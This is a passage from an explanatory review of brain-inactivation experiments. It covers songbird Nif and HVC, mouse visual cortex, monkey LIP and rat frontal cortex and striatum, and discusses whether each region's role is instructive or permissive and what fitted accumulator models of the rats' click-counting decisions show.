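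Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds. The birds did not sing on the first day, and when they started again two days after surgery, their songs were close to normal. The team then injected muscimol into Nif in five birds. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had lost their structure, and the lengths of their syllables resembled those of birds without an HVC. The drug had probably not leaked into HVC, because the same dose had no effect when the team injected it closer to HVC, a third to half a millimetre above Nif.

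So birds could sing two days after Nif was destroyed, even though silencing it disrupted their song immediately. Nobody knew what happened in the first hours after a lesion, because surgery keeps birds quiet for a day or two. To find out, Otchy and colleagues implanted electrodes in Nif and HVC on one side of the brain, let the birds recover, and later burned out Nif with an electric current while the birds moved freely. They destroyed more than 80% of it in four of eleven birds and followed those four.

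HVC's background activity dropped at once. It then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours, regaining roughly 63% of the loss in that time. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average, and some of these early songs were severely degraded. Even when a song sounded like the old one, the pattern of HVC activity during it was very different. By the second day the songs were reliably back to their old form, and by the third day the HVC pattern differed from the original by no more than the recordings normally drift. The more of Nif the current had destroyed, the more HVC's activity initially changed, which suggests that the missing input caused the change, not the current itself.

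To explain the recovery, the team modelled HVC as a chain of neurons in which each link excites the next, with extra input from Nif. Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron fires when its input reaches 10, and that it gets 8 from the previous link and 3 from Nif. The total of 11 is enough to pass the signal down the chain, but without Nif the neuron gets only 8, so it stays silent and the song stops there. Neurons tend to regulate their own activity, however, and one that has been too quiet can become easier to excite. If this neuron's threshold gradually falls to 8 or lower, the previous link alone can make it fire again. The order of the links, which carries the timing of the song, stays the same throughout.

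In the full model, Nif's input differed from neuron to neuron and varied over time, so losing it made the signal travel slowly and often stop early. The model therefore predicted that birds without Nif would at first sing too slowly and break off their songs, and that both faults would disappear as the neurons adjusted. The lesioned birds showed both faults and then recovered. Changing connection strength or the neurons' electrical resistance worked about as well in the model as changing the threshold, and Otchy and colleagues do not rule out other mechanisms. The birds with damage on one side were also singing while they recovered, so practice could have helped them, but it is unlikely to be the main cause because the pattern of activity in HVC recovered mostly overnight.

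This is a much fuller account than "Nif is necessary for song", which is all the muscimol experiment would have suggested on its own. To get it, the team had to record from a second area, watch the effect change over several days, and build a model whose predictions could have failed.

### Instructive and permissive roles

Otchy and colleagues describe the difference with two terms from genetics. A circuit is *instructive* for a behaviour if it contributes essential information or computation that the system producing the behaviour cannot get elsewhere. It is *permissive* if the behaviour currently depends on its activity but the circuit provides no essential information for the computations or memories involved. By these definitions, Nif is permissive for adult song, and motor cortex is probably permissive for the lever sequence.

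The same area can have both roles, depending on the behaviour. Young birds need signals from Nif to learn a song by imitation, and rats need motor cortex to learn the lever sequence. Anderson and Sternberg's example of a permissive part was petrol, and a car that has run out will not start until someone refuels it. Permissive inputs in the brain may be different, because the neurons that lose them can adjust.

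Ölveczky told Scientific American that techniques such as optogenetics may show that a circuit can perform a function without showing that it normally does. In *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) still consider these tools useful for building models of how the brain works, but warn that results are hard to interpret when functions are spread over large networks.

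Lesions are not always more reliable than temporary silencing. A lesion study can start testing too late, after another area has taken over, and a lesion can also kill neurons elsewhere that depended on the lost tissue. Results from other mouse experiments, which Quintana and colleagues review in the study described next, are also mixed. Mice that lost the whisker area of cortex regained the ability to do a whisker task in about two days, but only with experience of the task. Mice that lost auditory cortex could tell tones apart again within hours, yet mice whose auditory cortex was silenced with light for a similar time did not recover.

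### Silencing visual cortex in three stages

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, propose a way to tell the two roles apart in a single animal. They studied V1, the first area of cortex to process signals from the eyes. Mice had to lick when they saw a striped patch of varying contrast on a screen. The main measure was the detection threshold, the contrast at which a mouse's hit rate was halfway between its lowest and highest values.

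Seven mice did much worse the day after losing V1 on one side, then improved substantially over the following week but did not fully recover. By then the visual thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to V1, had also lost many of its neurons on the damaged side. The lesions alone therefore left it unclear whether the remaining deficit came from the loss of V1 or the loss of thalamic neurons.

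In thirteen other mice, the experimenters used light to silence V1, first on a third of trials, then for whole sessions of about an hour on six consecutive days, and finally on a third of trials again. The last stage is the most informative because the two accounts make different predictions about it.

| Silencing of V1 | If V1 is permissive | If V1 normally supplies the information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
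| On a third of trials | Deficit | Deficit | Deficit |
| For whole sessions | Recovery as other areas readjust | Recovery as mice use another source | Recovery |
| On a third of trials again | Little or no deficit | Deficit returns | Deficit returned |

The mice recovered, though perhaps not as quickly as the text of Quintana and colleagues' paper implies. In the text, they report that on the first full day of continuous silencing the mice's thresholds were better than on silenced trials in the first stage, and not reliably different from those on normal trials. But the figure legend gives different statistics for that day, which indicate that the mice were still clearly worse than normal. The evidence is more consistent for the sixth day, when thresholds were reliably better than on the silenced trials of the third stage and not reliably different from those on the unsilenced trials.

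Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the default source of information for this task, and that other areas can replace it but mice rely on V1 again when they can. The researchers also considered whether a downstream area had adjusted to the loss of V1, as HVC did to the loss of Nif, and then lost that adjustment before the third stage. V1 worked normally between sessions, so an adjustment lost this easily should have worn off every night, and the mice should have begun each day badly. But their hit rates in the first fifth of a session were about the same as at the end of the previous one.

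This is good evidence against a simple permissive role, but it leaves some doubt. In the first and third stages the light came on at most three seconds before the patch appeared, so the rest of the brain lost its input from V1 suddenly and repeatedly. In the second stage the light was already on when the session began. A downstream area might learn over several days to work without V1 but still fail whenever V1 suddenly went quiet, so the deficit would return in the third stage even if V1 were permissive. Separate recordings also showed that continuous light reduced V1's firing by about 76%, so the mice may partly have learned to use a weaker signal from V1 itself. However, mice with no V1 on that side also recovered, which suggests that other areas could support much of the recovered performance.

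The definition of "instructive" also poses a small problem. Otchy and colleagues reserve the word for information that is not available elsewhere, and mice evidently can get information about contrast from outside V1. Quintana and colleagues use it more loosely, for the source that the animal normally relies on. In either sense, an instructive area need not compute much. Region U in the earlier example would count as instructive whether it added up the evidence or only relayed the total. The three-stage test can therefore suggest that V1's signals matter to the mouse, but it doesn't show how V1 processes them.

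### A monkey area that seemed not to matter

Research on how monkeys judge the direction of moving dots raised the opposite problem, that an area may contribute to a task even though silencing it leaves no lasting deficit. In the model that van Bree described, the area that signals motion is usually thought to be the middle temporal area (MT), and the area that accumulates the evidence is usually thought to be the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). The firing rate of many LIP neurons rises gradually while a monkey is deciding to look toward a particular spot, and it rises faster when the motion is stronger, as it should if these neurons accumulate evidence.

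Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from LIP and MT in two monkeys and then silenced each area with muscimol. They measured how well a neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus was the same, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIP neurons averaged 0.70 and MT neurons 0.54, but silencing MT had a larger effect than silencing LIP.

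| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| How well firing predicted the choice | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Silencing sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7%, not statistically reliable |

Silencing LIP also did not bias the monkeys toward one side or make them rely more on early or late motion. Electrodes confirmed that the drug had quieted the neurons. The drug also affected a different task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered spots for a reward. With LIP silenced on one side of the brain, they chose the spot on the opposite side of space about 9% less often.

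Katz and colleagues looked for compensation in several ways. They found no sign that performance started badly and then improved, either within sessions or over weeks. In 13 of the 21 sessions, they tested the monkeys while the drug was being infused. In six further sessions, they put both choice targets on the affected side, so that the LIP in the other hemisphere could not easily help, and still saw no clear effect. They conclude that LIP's activity does not seem critical for computing these decisions and may result from feedback from other areas or from long training. But they allow that LIP may contribute alongside other areas that make it unnecessary in this task.

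Others had reported a similar null result for parietal cortex in rats. The published reviews of Erlich, Brunton and colleagues' *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations* (2015) raise the concern that the drug may have reached only part of the area and that the spared neurons may have compensated. The same concern applies to monkeys, because Katz and colleagues estimated that they had silenced tissue up to about 2.5 mm from the injection, which includes much but not all of LIP.

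Yang Zhou and David Freedman (2019) then found that silencing LIP did impair monkeys' decisions about moving dots. The monkeys looked at a green spot if the dots moved up and to the left, and at a red spot if they moved the opposite way (UChicago Medicine, *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions*). Freedman suggests that Katz and colleagues tested LIP's role in planning an action, such as looking left or right, but that LIP is more involved in interpreting what the animal sees. However, the researchers who next studied the question call the bias that Zhou and Freedman found "vanishingly small" and explain the disagreement differently.

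### A bias that faded while the neurons stayed silent

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, mapped LIP in each of four monkeys to find its decision-related neurons, then tried to silence most of them on one side of the brain. They used muscimol in three monkeys and chemogenetics in the fourth. Two monkeys judged whether dots were drifting left or right, and the other two judged which of two spots had appeared first. All four answered by looking to one side or the other.

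In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. In sessions with a clear early bias, they were right on only about 60% of trials when the correct answer was on that side, compared with 80% to 100% when it was on the other. The bias shrank over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500. In the three monkeys given muscimol, it also shrank from one session to the next. An electrode left in LIP showed that the neurons were still silent when the bias disappeared.

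At the end of their sessions, two of the monkeys chose between equal pieces of fruit that the experimenters held out, one on each side. The monkeys still strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side, so they had recovered on the task they had been performing but not in general.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Jeurissen and colleagues studied the fading only in sessions that began with a statistically reliable bias, and sessions selected for a large early bias will tend to show a smaller one later by chance. In one monkey, the change over trials was also only statistically borderline. But chance is unlikely to explain why the bias disappeared almost completely in most sessions, especially since the change was highly statistically reliable in the other three monkeys.

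The fading could explain why earlier studies found little. Jeurissen and colleagues silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, and they suspect that in the earlier experiments the remaining LIP neurons compensated too quickly for anyone to notice. This fits one of their own sessions, in which they injected 8 microlitres of muscimol instead of their usual 20 and saw no effect. Katz and colleagues had injected 7.4 microlitres on average. But the session was the monkey's fourth, when the bias would probably have been weaker anyway. Katz and colleagues had also found that larger doses did not produce larger effects in their monkeys, although most of their doses may have been too similar to reveal a difference.

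Jeurissen and colleagues also suggest that the moving patches in Katz and colleagues' display were so conspicuous that the monkeys had little reason to add up evidence over time. If a single glance is enough, LIP has nothing to accumulate. This explanation seems less convincing, because when Katz and colleagues silenced MT, motion at every stage of the trial lost influence over the choice by roughly the same amount. That suggests the monkeys normally used motion from the whole trial.

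The new result makes it likely that LIP contributes to these decisions, but it does little to show whether LIP accumulates evidence. The monkeys mostly became biased against one side, and only some became less sensitive to the stimulus. Jeurissen and colleagues compare the effect to what happens when one answer becomes less likely or less valuable, and a monkey could show such a bias if LIP only marked how attractive each target was. But LIP in the other hemisphere was still working and carries evidence for both answers, so even if LIP does accumulate evidence, silencing it in one hemisphere might cause only a bias.

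In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) recorded 3,566 LIP neurons while two monkeys made one eye movement when they had finished deciding and a later one to give their answer. Largely separate groups of neurons tracked when the decision would end and what it would be, and activity related to the answer increasingly predicted later activity related to stopping. These findings are still correlations, though much more detailed than those Katz and colleagues had. An area that received a running copy of a decision made elsewhere could show many of the same patterns.

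### Did the area never do the job, or did others take over?

An animal's recovery after losing a brain area has two main explanations. Either the area never did the job and its loss only disrupted the areas that did, or it normally did the job and other areas took over. Both predict a deficit that fades, so they can be distinguished only by observations other than the recovery itself.

| Observation | The area never did the job | Others took over |
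|---|---|---|
| Recovery without practice | Expected | Possible if a backup was already in place |
| Area works again, then experimenters silence it briefly | Little deficit, if the adjustment lasts | Deficit returns, if animals go back to the area |
| Silencing the suspected substitute | About as harmful before the loss as after | More harmful after the loss |

For Nif, the evidence favours the first reading. Birds with lesions on both sides recovered without singing in the meantime, they then sang their old songs, and the same pattern of activity returned in an area already known to be essential for song. The rats' recovery looks similar in the first two respects, but without recordings from the circuits that run the lever sequence, we can't rule out a ready backup. V1 fits the second reading better because the deficit came back.

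The cause of recovery is less clear for LIP. The monkeys were doing the task throughout their recovery, so the bias could have faded because they made several hundred decisions or because an hour or so passed. An experimenter could test this by silencing LIP and letting the monkey rest for as long as recovery usually takes before starting the trials. If the monkey then showed no bias, recovery would not require practice.

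The improvement across sessions is stronger evidence that other areas took over. After each silencing session the monkeys did no tasks for at least three days, during which LIP presumably worked normally again. If other areas had only adjusted their excitability to a missing input, they would probably have adjusted back in that time, whereas something the monkeys had learned could last longer. Quintana and colleagues made the same argument from their daily sessions. However, nobody measured how long such adjustments last in these areas.

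Jeurissen and colleagues do not know which areas those might be. The candidates include the unsilenced part of LIP, LIP in the other hemisphere, and areas of frontal cortex whose neurons behave similarly. In *Functional imaging reveals rapid reorganization of cortical activity after parietal inactivation*, Wilke, Kagan and Andersen (2012) scanned monkeys' brains while LIP was silenced on one side. When the monkeys chose between two targets and picked the one on the affected side, activity was higher than usual in several frontal and parieto-temporal areas of both hemispheres. We should expect this if those areas were helping, but the higher activity might also be a side effect of a difficult choice.

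Silencing one area and recording from another, as Otchy and colleagues did with HVC, can be more informative. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023), experimenters silenced the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure involved in eye movements, and recorded from LIP. Activity in LIP built up for longer and reached a higher level before the monkey committed to a choice. This suggests that a mechanism downstream of LIP detects when the build-up is large enough, and that silencing the colliculus impaired this mechanism. A deficit in the monkey's choices alone would not have shown which step had changed.

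The last row of the table describes the most direct test for LIP. If the frontal areas take over, silencing them should impair a monkey's decisions more after it has recovered from the loss of LIP than when LIP is working. The comparison matters because an area that had been making the decision all along would be needed in both cases. The experimenter would have to silence LIP, wait for the bias to fade, and then silence the second area in the same session while LIP was still silenced.

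## Rat frontal cortex and a fitted model of the decision

When Jeurissen and colleagues silenced LIP on one side of the brain, their monkeys mostly became biased against one answer, which could arise at almost any step between stimulus and response. Carlos Brody's laboratory at Princeton faced a similar problem in rats. The lab fitted an equation for the whole decision to the animals' choices with and without a working brain area, and looked at which terms had changed. In *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, Jeffrey Erlich, Bingni Brunton and colleagues did this for two areas of rat cortex: the frontal orienting fields (FOF), which help rats plan turns left or right, and the posterior parietal cortex (PPC), a possible counterpart of the monkey region that contains LIP.

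### Counting clicks

The rat pokes its nose into the middle hole of three and keeps it there for two seconds. For between 0.1 and 1 second of that time, a loudspeaker on each side plays clicks at random moments, about 40 a second in total. When a light in the middle hole goes out, the rat can get water by poking its nose into the hole on the side that played more clicks. The task is easy when one side plays 39 clicks a second and the other plays 1, and hard when the rates are 21 and 19.

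About a tenth of the trials have no clicks. In these, one of the side holes lights up after the rat leaves the middle, and the rat only has to go there. A rat that could no longer turn, or no longer wanted water, would fail these trials too.

The experimenters know when every click occurred. Two trials can have the same number of clicks on each side but in a different order, and the analysis depends heavily on such differences.

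### An equation for the running total

The model, which Brunton, Matthew Botvinick and Brody had published in 2013, keeps a single running total, *a*. Each click on the right adds about 1 to it and each click on the left subtracts about 1. Over a very short time *dt*, the total changes by

da = λa dt + C(ηR δR − ηL δL) dt + σₐ dW

Here δR and δL are pulses at the moments of the right and left clicks, and are zero otherwise. *C* is the size of a click, which is normally 1 but can shrink just after another click because hearing adapts. Each η is a random number that averages 1, so some clicks count for more than others. The last term is noise that disturbs the total even when nothing is playing. If the total reaches a bound, *B*, in either direction, it stays there regardless of later clicks. When the clicks end, the rat goes right if *a* is above a borderline, Þ, and left if it isn't. On a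 fraction of trials, called lapses, it chooses at random instead.

The parameter λ determines how the total changes between clicks. If λ is zero, every click keeps its full value. If λ is negative, the total leaks toward zero, and a click that came *t* seconds before the end is worth e^(λ*t*) of its original value. If λ is positive, the total drifts away from zero and early clicks grow in value. Researchers often quote the time constant, 1/λ, the time it takes a click's value to shrink or grow by a factor of about 2.7.

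For any set of parameter values and any sequence of clicks, the model gives the probability that the rat will go right. Fitting the model means finding the values that make the rats' choices most probable. The table compares the values for a perfect counter with those from two of Erlich and colleagues' fits, one to all 14 rats on days without the drug and one to four rats with the FOF silenced on both sides.

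| Parameter | Perfect counter | Days without the drug | FOF silenced on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ, per second | 0 | +1.2 | −4.1 |
| Noise added with the clicks | 0 | 58 | 238 |
| Noise in the total itself | 0 | near 0 | 62 |
| Bound, *B* | none | 16 | 22 |
| Borderline, Þ | 0 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| Lapse rate | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

On ordinary days, the time constant was about 0.8 seconds and the total was somewhat unstable rather than leaky. By the equation, if the total stayed below the bound, a click at the start of a one-second trial would count about 3.4 times as much as one at the end. But a separate analysis showed that clicks from every part of the trial influenced the rats' choices.

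### Forgetting clicks or ignoring them

Erlich and colleagues first injected 300 nanograms of muscimol into the FOF on each side, and the rats stopped doing the task. With 75 nanograms per side, the rats kept working, but their accuracy on the click trials fell by about 10 percentage points. They did as well as usual when they only had to go to a lit hole.

The silenced rats might have been forgetting early clicks (a leak), or ignoring all the clicks on some trials and guessing (a lapse). Researchers usually summarize such data with a curve showing how often the rat goes right for each difference between the numbers of right and left clicks. Both faults flatten this curve, so it can't distinguish them.

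Suppose the clicks come in two bursts, an early one 0.5 seconds before the end and a late one at the very end, and the right side always has two more clicks in total. With a leak time constant of 0.24 seconds, the effect of the early burst has decayed to about an eighth of its original size by the time the rat chooses. A second rat has no leak but guesses on half of all trials.

| Early burst, late burst | Leaky rat's final total | Leaky rat goes right | Lapsing rat goes right |
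|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +1.1 | Always | 75% of the time |
| 0, +2 | +2.0 | Always | 75% of the time |
| −1, +3 | +2.9 | Always | 75% of the time |
| +3, −1 | −0.6 | Never | 75% of the time |

If the four kinds of trial are equally common, both rats go right 75% of the time. The difference is +2 in every row, so both rats have the same point on the curve. But the leaky rat makes all its mistakes when the early and late clicks favor different sides, while the lapsing rat makes mistakes on every kind of trial.

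A fit that uses the click times can detect this. Say a rat goes right on the first three trials and left on the fourth. If we allow the leaky account a 5% chance of error on each trial, it gives these four choices a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. The lapsing account gives them 0.75³ × 0.25, or about 0.11. Researchers usually add up the logarithms of each trial's probability to get the log likelihood. It is about −0.2 for the leak and −2.2 for the lapse, and the value closer to zero indicates the better fit.

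Erlich and colleagues fitted the model to the 1,809 trials with the FOF silenced on both sides. The log likelihood was −1121.1 when they let only λ change from its usual value, −1221.6 when they let only the borderline change, and −1102.5 when they left all nine parameters free. Changing only the lapse rate reproduced the overall curve fairly well but fitted the individual trials very badly. Because extra parameters always improve a fit at least a little, they compared the models using two standard penalties for added parameters. The model in which only λ changed did better under the stricter penalty, and the full model did better under the milder one. Changing λ therefore explains most of the deficit but perhaps not all of it.

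The raw data are consistent with the fitted model. Silencing hardly affected trials shorter than a quarter of a second, which leave little time to forget anything, and it impaired performance more on longer trials. Late clicks also influenced the decision more than early ones.

The size of the leak is less certain than its existence. The full model gave a time constant of 0.24 seconds, but when only λ could change, its best value was −12.4, a time constant of 0.08 seconds. This is presumably because the leak then had to account for errors that were explained by noise in the full model. Refitting the full model to 300 random resamplings of the trials gave a 95% range for λ of −7.9 to −1.3, or roughly 0.13 to 0.76 seconds. The comparison with ordinary days is also rough, because the ordinary values come from all 14 rats pooled. One of the four rats silenced on both sides had a λ of about −2.7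 even without the drug, which is within that 95% range.

### Where the memory is lost

The fitted leak describes the rats' choices, and more than one mechanism in the brain could produce it. Erlich and colleagues consider two. The FOF may be part of the accumulator, which becomes leaky without it. Or the accumulator may be elsewhere, and the FOF may carry its output toward the movement. Silencing the FOF would then cut off the intact accumulator, and the rat would have to rely on other pathways with shorter memories, perhaps a direct one from auditory cortex to the striatum. *Rats optimally accumulate and discount evidence in a dynamic environment* (2017) describes this second possibility as a proposal for several integrating networks with different timescales.

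On the trial with bursts of +3 and −1, if the FOF is the accumulator and silencing makes it leak, the final total is −0.6 and the rat goes left. If the FOF only relays a perfect total of +2 from elsewhere, silencing it leaves the rat with a leaky backup whose total is −0.6, and the rat again goes left. The equation has only one running total, so fitting it gives the same λ in both cases. The summing and relaying designs in the earlier example had the same problem, and fitting the model more carefully would not remove it.

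The FOF might also be permissive, as Nif is for adult song, and an accumulator elsewhere might leak when it loses input from the FOF. The side-specific effects described next make this unlikely to be the FOF's only role but do not rule it out.

### Four kinds of bias

When Erlich and colleagues silenced the FOF on only one side, the rats strongly favoured that side. They were 52 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer was on the silenced side than when it was on the opposite side, where they performed at chance even on the easiest trials. Again they had no trouble going to a lit hole. The effect was much larger than that of silencing both sides, but the doses were also larger, at 150 or 300 nanograms.

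Erlich and colleagues considered four explanations, each of which changes one parameter of the model. Clicks from the side opposite the silenced FOF might count for less, or they might be noisier. The running total might shift toward the silenced side just before the choice. Or the rat might choose normally, and then some fraction of its choices for the opposite side might be reversed. They call this last explanation a post-categorisation bias, because it acts after the total has become a choice between left and right.

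The next table compares the predictions for a trial in which an experimenter silences the left FOF and more clicks play on the right. It leaves out noise and uses invented values for three of the biases. The last row gives the log likelihoods from the rats' 3,836 trials.

| Right clicks, left clicks | Half of right choices reversed | Right clicks count half | Total shifted left by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
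| 22, 18 | Right half the time | −7, left | −6, left |
| 30, 10 | Right half the time | +5, right | +10, right |
| 100, 0 | Right half the time | +50, right | +90, right |
| Log likelihood for the rats | −1963.1 | −2013.1 | −2217.4 |

The model with noisier clicks fit worst, at −2272.7. The best-fitting model reversed 52% of choices for the opposite side. Erlich and colleagues also left out each of the 30 sessions in turn, fitted the models to the remaining sessions, and used them to predict the one left out. The reversal model again did best.

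The most persuasive test, which corresponds to the third row, comes from sessions that included some trials on which only one speaker played, at 100 clicks a second. Silencing one FOF biased choices about as much on these trials as on ordinary ones. If it had merely made clicks on that side count for less, the rats should still have chosen correctly on nearly all of these trials, because there were no clicks on the other side. The effect of silencing one FOF therefore hardly depends on the strength of the evidence.

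This is easier to explain if the FOF comes after the accumulator. But the fit can't show that the fault occurs after categorisation, as the word "post-categorisation" implies. Suppose that on 52% of trials the rat ignored the clicks from the beginning and went to the silenced side, and that it chose normally on the rest. Its chance of choosing the opposite side would be 48% of what it was before, whatever the clicks, just as if 52% of those choices had been reversed at the last moment. The two accounts assign the same probability to the rat's choice on every trial, so they have the same likelihood. A later study from the same laboratory calls this kind of parameter an asymmetric lapse rate, a term that doesn't specify when the fault occurs.

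Erlich and colleagues prefer the view that the FOF is part of the output pathway, partly because it is simpler. They acknowledge that silencing one side may create an imbalance strong enough to hide a subtler contribution to accumulation.

### Silencing the FOF for half a second

To test whether timing mattered, Hanks, Kopec and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct relationships of parietal and prefrontal cortices to evidence accumulation*, used light to silence the FOF on one side during selected parts of the trial. Silencing it throughout the trial biased choices toward the silenced side by about 10 percentage points. When the clicks lasted one second, silencing the FOF for only the second half had the same effect, while silencing it for only the first half had no reliable effect. In other rats, silencing the FOF for just the last quarter-second of the clicks produced a bias of about 5 points,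 while silencing it for the quarter-second before that produced no reliable bias.

The FOF behaves like the relay in the earlier summing example, which early silencing did not harm. The result also makes it less plausible that the rat stopped listening when its FOF was silenced, since early silencing should then have had an effect as well. Early silencing should probably also have disrupted an accumulator that needed steady input from the FOF.

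Hanks and colleagues silenced the FOF on only one side at a time, and their light reached only about three quarters of a millimetre into the tissue. If each side held a copy of the running total, the intact copy might have restored the other when the light went off. Silencing both sides in the first half would better test whether the FOF holds any of the evidence.

Their recordings support the same conclusion as the silencing. In both the FOF and the PPC, average firing ramped up during the clicks, as it does in monkey LIP. This looks like accumulation, but average firing can rise gradually even if firing doesn't do so on any single trial. If a neuron jumps from a low rate to a high one when clicks on the right begin to outnumber those on the left, at a different moment on each trial, its average over many trials will be a smooth ramp.

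Hanks and colleagues therefore used the fitted model to estimate the running total at each moment of each trial, and plotted each neuron's firing against it. Firing in the PPC changed smoothly with the total. Firing in the FOF depended mostly on whether the total was above or below zero, and the curve was nearly three times as steep at zero as in the PPC. They conclude that FOF activity roughly indicates, at each moment, which side the rat would choose if the clicks stopped then. This analysis depends on the accuracy of the model's estimates, but the difference between the areas remained when they halved or doubled the time constant or the bound. *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields* also reports that FOF neurons encoded the upcoming choice in a later version of the task, in which the evidence could change during a trial, including across the changes of mind that a model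 predicted.

The PPC mattered much less, although its neurons looked more like an accumulator. In Erlich and colleagues' experiments, silencing it on both sides lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points, and silencing one side produced no reliable bias even at doses of up to 2,500 nanograms. The drug evidently had an effect, because on trials when both side ports were lit and either one gave a reward, a normal dose on one side shifted the rats' choices toward that side by 26 points. With both FOFs silenced, silencing one PPC also biased choices on the click trials by about 15 points. The PPC may therefore have a weak influence on these decisions that the FOF normally overrides. Its graded signal, like the activity in monkey LIP, is poor evidence that the choice depends on the PPC. Erlich and colleagues suggest that the rat may instead use the signal to judge confidence.

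### A better candidate for the accumulator

If neither cortical area accumulates the clicks, something else must. In *Causal contribution and dynamical encoding in the striatum during evidence accumulation*, Yartsev, Hanks and colleagues (2018) tested the front upper part of the striatum, which gets input from both areas. They set three requirements for an accumulator: silencing it should impair the decision, its neurons should represent the total in a graded way, and its activity should affect the decision throughout the clicks.

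The striatum met all three. Muscimol on both sides lowered accuracy by about 13 points without affecting the lit-hole trials. The neurons' firing changed smoothly with the estimated total, and a single click changed the firing by a fixed, lasting amount. Silencing one side with light biased choices by about 10 points when done during the first half of the clicks and 13 points during the second half, a difference that could easily be chance. Silencing it before the clicks or during the movement had no reliable effect. In a direct comparison, Yartsev and colleagues also found that the first-half effect was significantly larger in the striatum than in the FOF, which is more convincing than noting that only one of the two effects was statistically reliable.

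In the fitted model, silencing the striatum increased noise, but the fit could not determine whether the extra noise was in the running total or in the clicks going into it. Yartsev and colleagues suspect the running total, though they can't explain how silencing the striatum would make it noisier. They say that silencing the FOF, by contrast, hardly changed the noise. That is true of the fits for silencing one side, but the best fit for silencing both FOFs had about four times the usual click noise. That estimate was too uncertain to show whether the increase was real.

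In the light experiments, silencing one side for a whole trial produced a bias of 9 points, no bigger than silencing it for either half, although the margins of error were wide. We would expect a bigger effect from the whole trial if silencing steadily pushed the running total toward that side. The striatum could still be an accumulator, or part of a larger one. It could also supply something that an accumulator elsewhere needs while the clicks are playing. Yartsev and colleagues call the striatum the first identified node of the network that accumulates evidence, and they leave open whether other regions contribute.

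In the earlier analysis of the FOF, Erlich and colleagues fitted the four one-sided biases one at a time and tried an eight-parameter version as a check. With better software, Yartsev and colleagues fitted all 11 parameters of the extended model to the same data at once and reached the same conclusion, so the reversal of choices was not an artefact of holding the other parameters fixed.

### A memory with two stable states

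The reversal parameter describes what the rats did but not the mechanism behind it. In *Rat prefrontal cortex inactivations during decision making* (2017), Piet and colleagues tried to model that mechanism with a two-node network. In networks of this kind, one node stands for "right" and the other for "left", and each typically excites itself and inhibits the other. The network's behavior depends on the strength of these connections.

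The state of such a network is like a ball in a landscape, with its position given by the difference in activity between the two nodes. With finely balanced connections, the ground is a flat valley floor. Each click pushes the ball slightly right or left, and it stays where it stops, so its position is a running total. The valley floor is a line attractor, a continuous row of states in which the network can rest. With stronger connections, there is a hill in the middle and a pit on each side. Each pit is an attractor, a state to which the network returns after a small disturbance. A ball that starts slightly to the right of the hilltop rolls into the right-hand pit, so the network turns a graded total into a choice. If the pits are deep and the network only receives a choice already made elsewhere, it works as a memory of that choice.

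Silencing the FOF on one side weakens one node, which tilts the ground. On the flat floor, the tilt moves every ball by a similar distance. A ball that ended far to the right on an easy trial stays on the right, and only balls near the middle cross over. The bias should therefore be largest on hard trials, as with the shifted total in the table. With two deep pits, the ball ends at the bottom of the same pit whether the trial was easy or hard. Noise is equally likely to knock it over the hill in either case, so the bias does not depend on the clicks.

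Piet and colleagues fitted models that treated the network as an integrator, a device for making the choice, or a memory. Only the memory model could account for the bias, and it also accounted for the effects of timed silencing. Those effects make sense if an accumulator elsewhere keeps updating the memory while the clicks are playing, since those updates would overwrite an early disturbance before the rat had to choose.

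The model also predicts that the deficit should depend on how long the rat has to remember. Suppose that, with one side silenced, a fifth of the memories for the opposite side flip in each half-second and none flip back. After half a second 80% are left, and after a full second 64%. Piet and colleagues report that the model correctly predicted a deficit that depended on the length of the memory when the FOF was silenced in a different task. This is better evidence than another good fit to the click trials, because a reversal parameter with a fixed value does not predict any effect of delay.

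The memory account also revises a suggestion by Erlich and colleagues, who thought that the FOF might make the choice by turning the total into "left" or "right". If the FOF is a memory, it only has to hold the choice. The evidence is still indirect, because Piet and colleagues compared three uses of one small network, and a real area might do some of the choosing and some of the remembering.

### What the fitted models assumed

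Using the model, Erlich and colleagues found that the rats were losing early clicks in particular and that the one-sided bias was unrelated to the strength of the evidence. Both findings led to further tests. Without the model, they could still have said that rats need the FOF to count clicks well, but the flattened curve might have suggested that the animals were inattentive. The findings also depended on the uneven timing of the clicks, a feature that most silencing experiments lack. If the clicks had come at a steady rate, the researchers could not have distinguished a leak from a lapse.

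The fits assume that a brain with a silenced region still makes decisions according to the same equation, with different parameter values. If a rat without its FOF changes to another strategy, such as listening only to the last few clicks, the closest match in the model is a leak. The fits also treat each parameter as constant through a trial, so they aren't well suited to experiments in which the light comes on halfway through. Yartsev and colleagues say that such experiments need models whose parameters can change over time.

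The model also assumes one accumulator for the whole animal. *Neural Population Dynamics Underlying Evidence Accumulation in Multiple Rat Brain Regions* (2021) fitted models jointly to choices and the activity of many neurons, and found very different accumulation models in the PPC, the FOF and the striatum. If each area has its own version of the total, the single λ fitted to choices is at best a summary of how they combine.

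Finally, the task and its model limit the roles that an area can appear to have. *The rat frontal orienting field dynamically encodes value for economic decisions* reports silencing the FOF in eight rats that were choosing between a certain reward and a gamble. The model of this task had a utility function, which relates the size of a reward to its worth, instead of a running total of clicks. Silencing the FOF changed the curvature of that function. A memory for "left" or "right" doesn't obviously explain why a rat would value gambles differently. Either the FOF does more than remember a choice, or at least one of the two models misdescribes the effect of silencing it.

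## One necessary region, several possible computations

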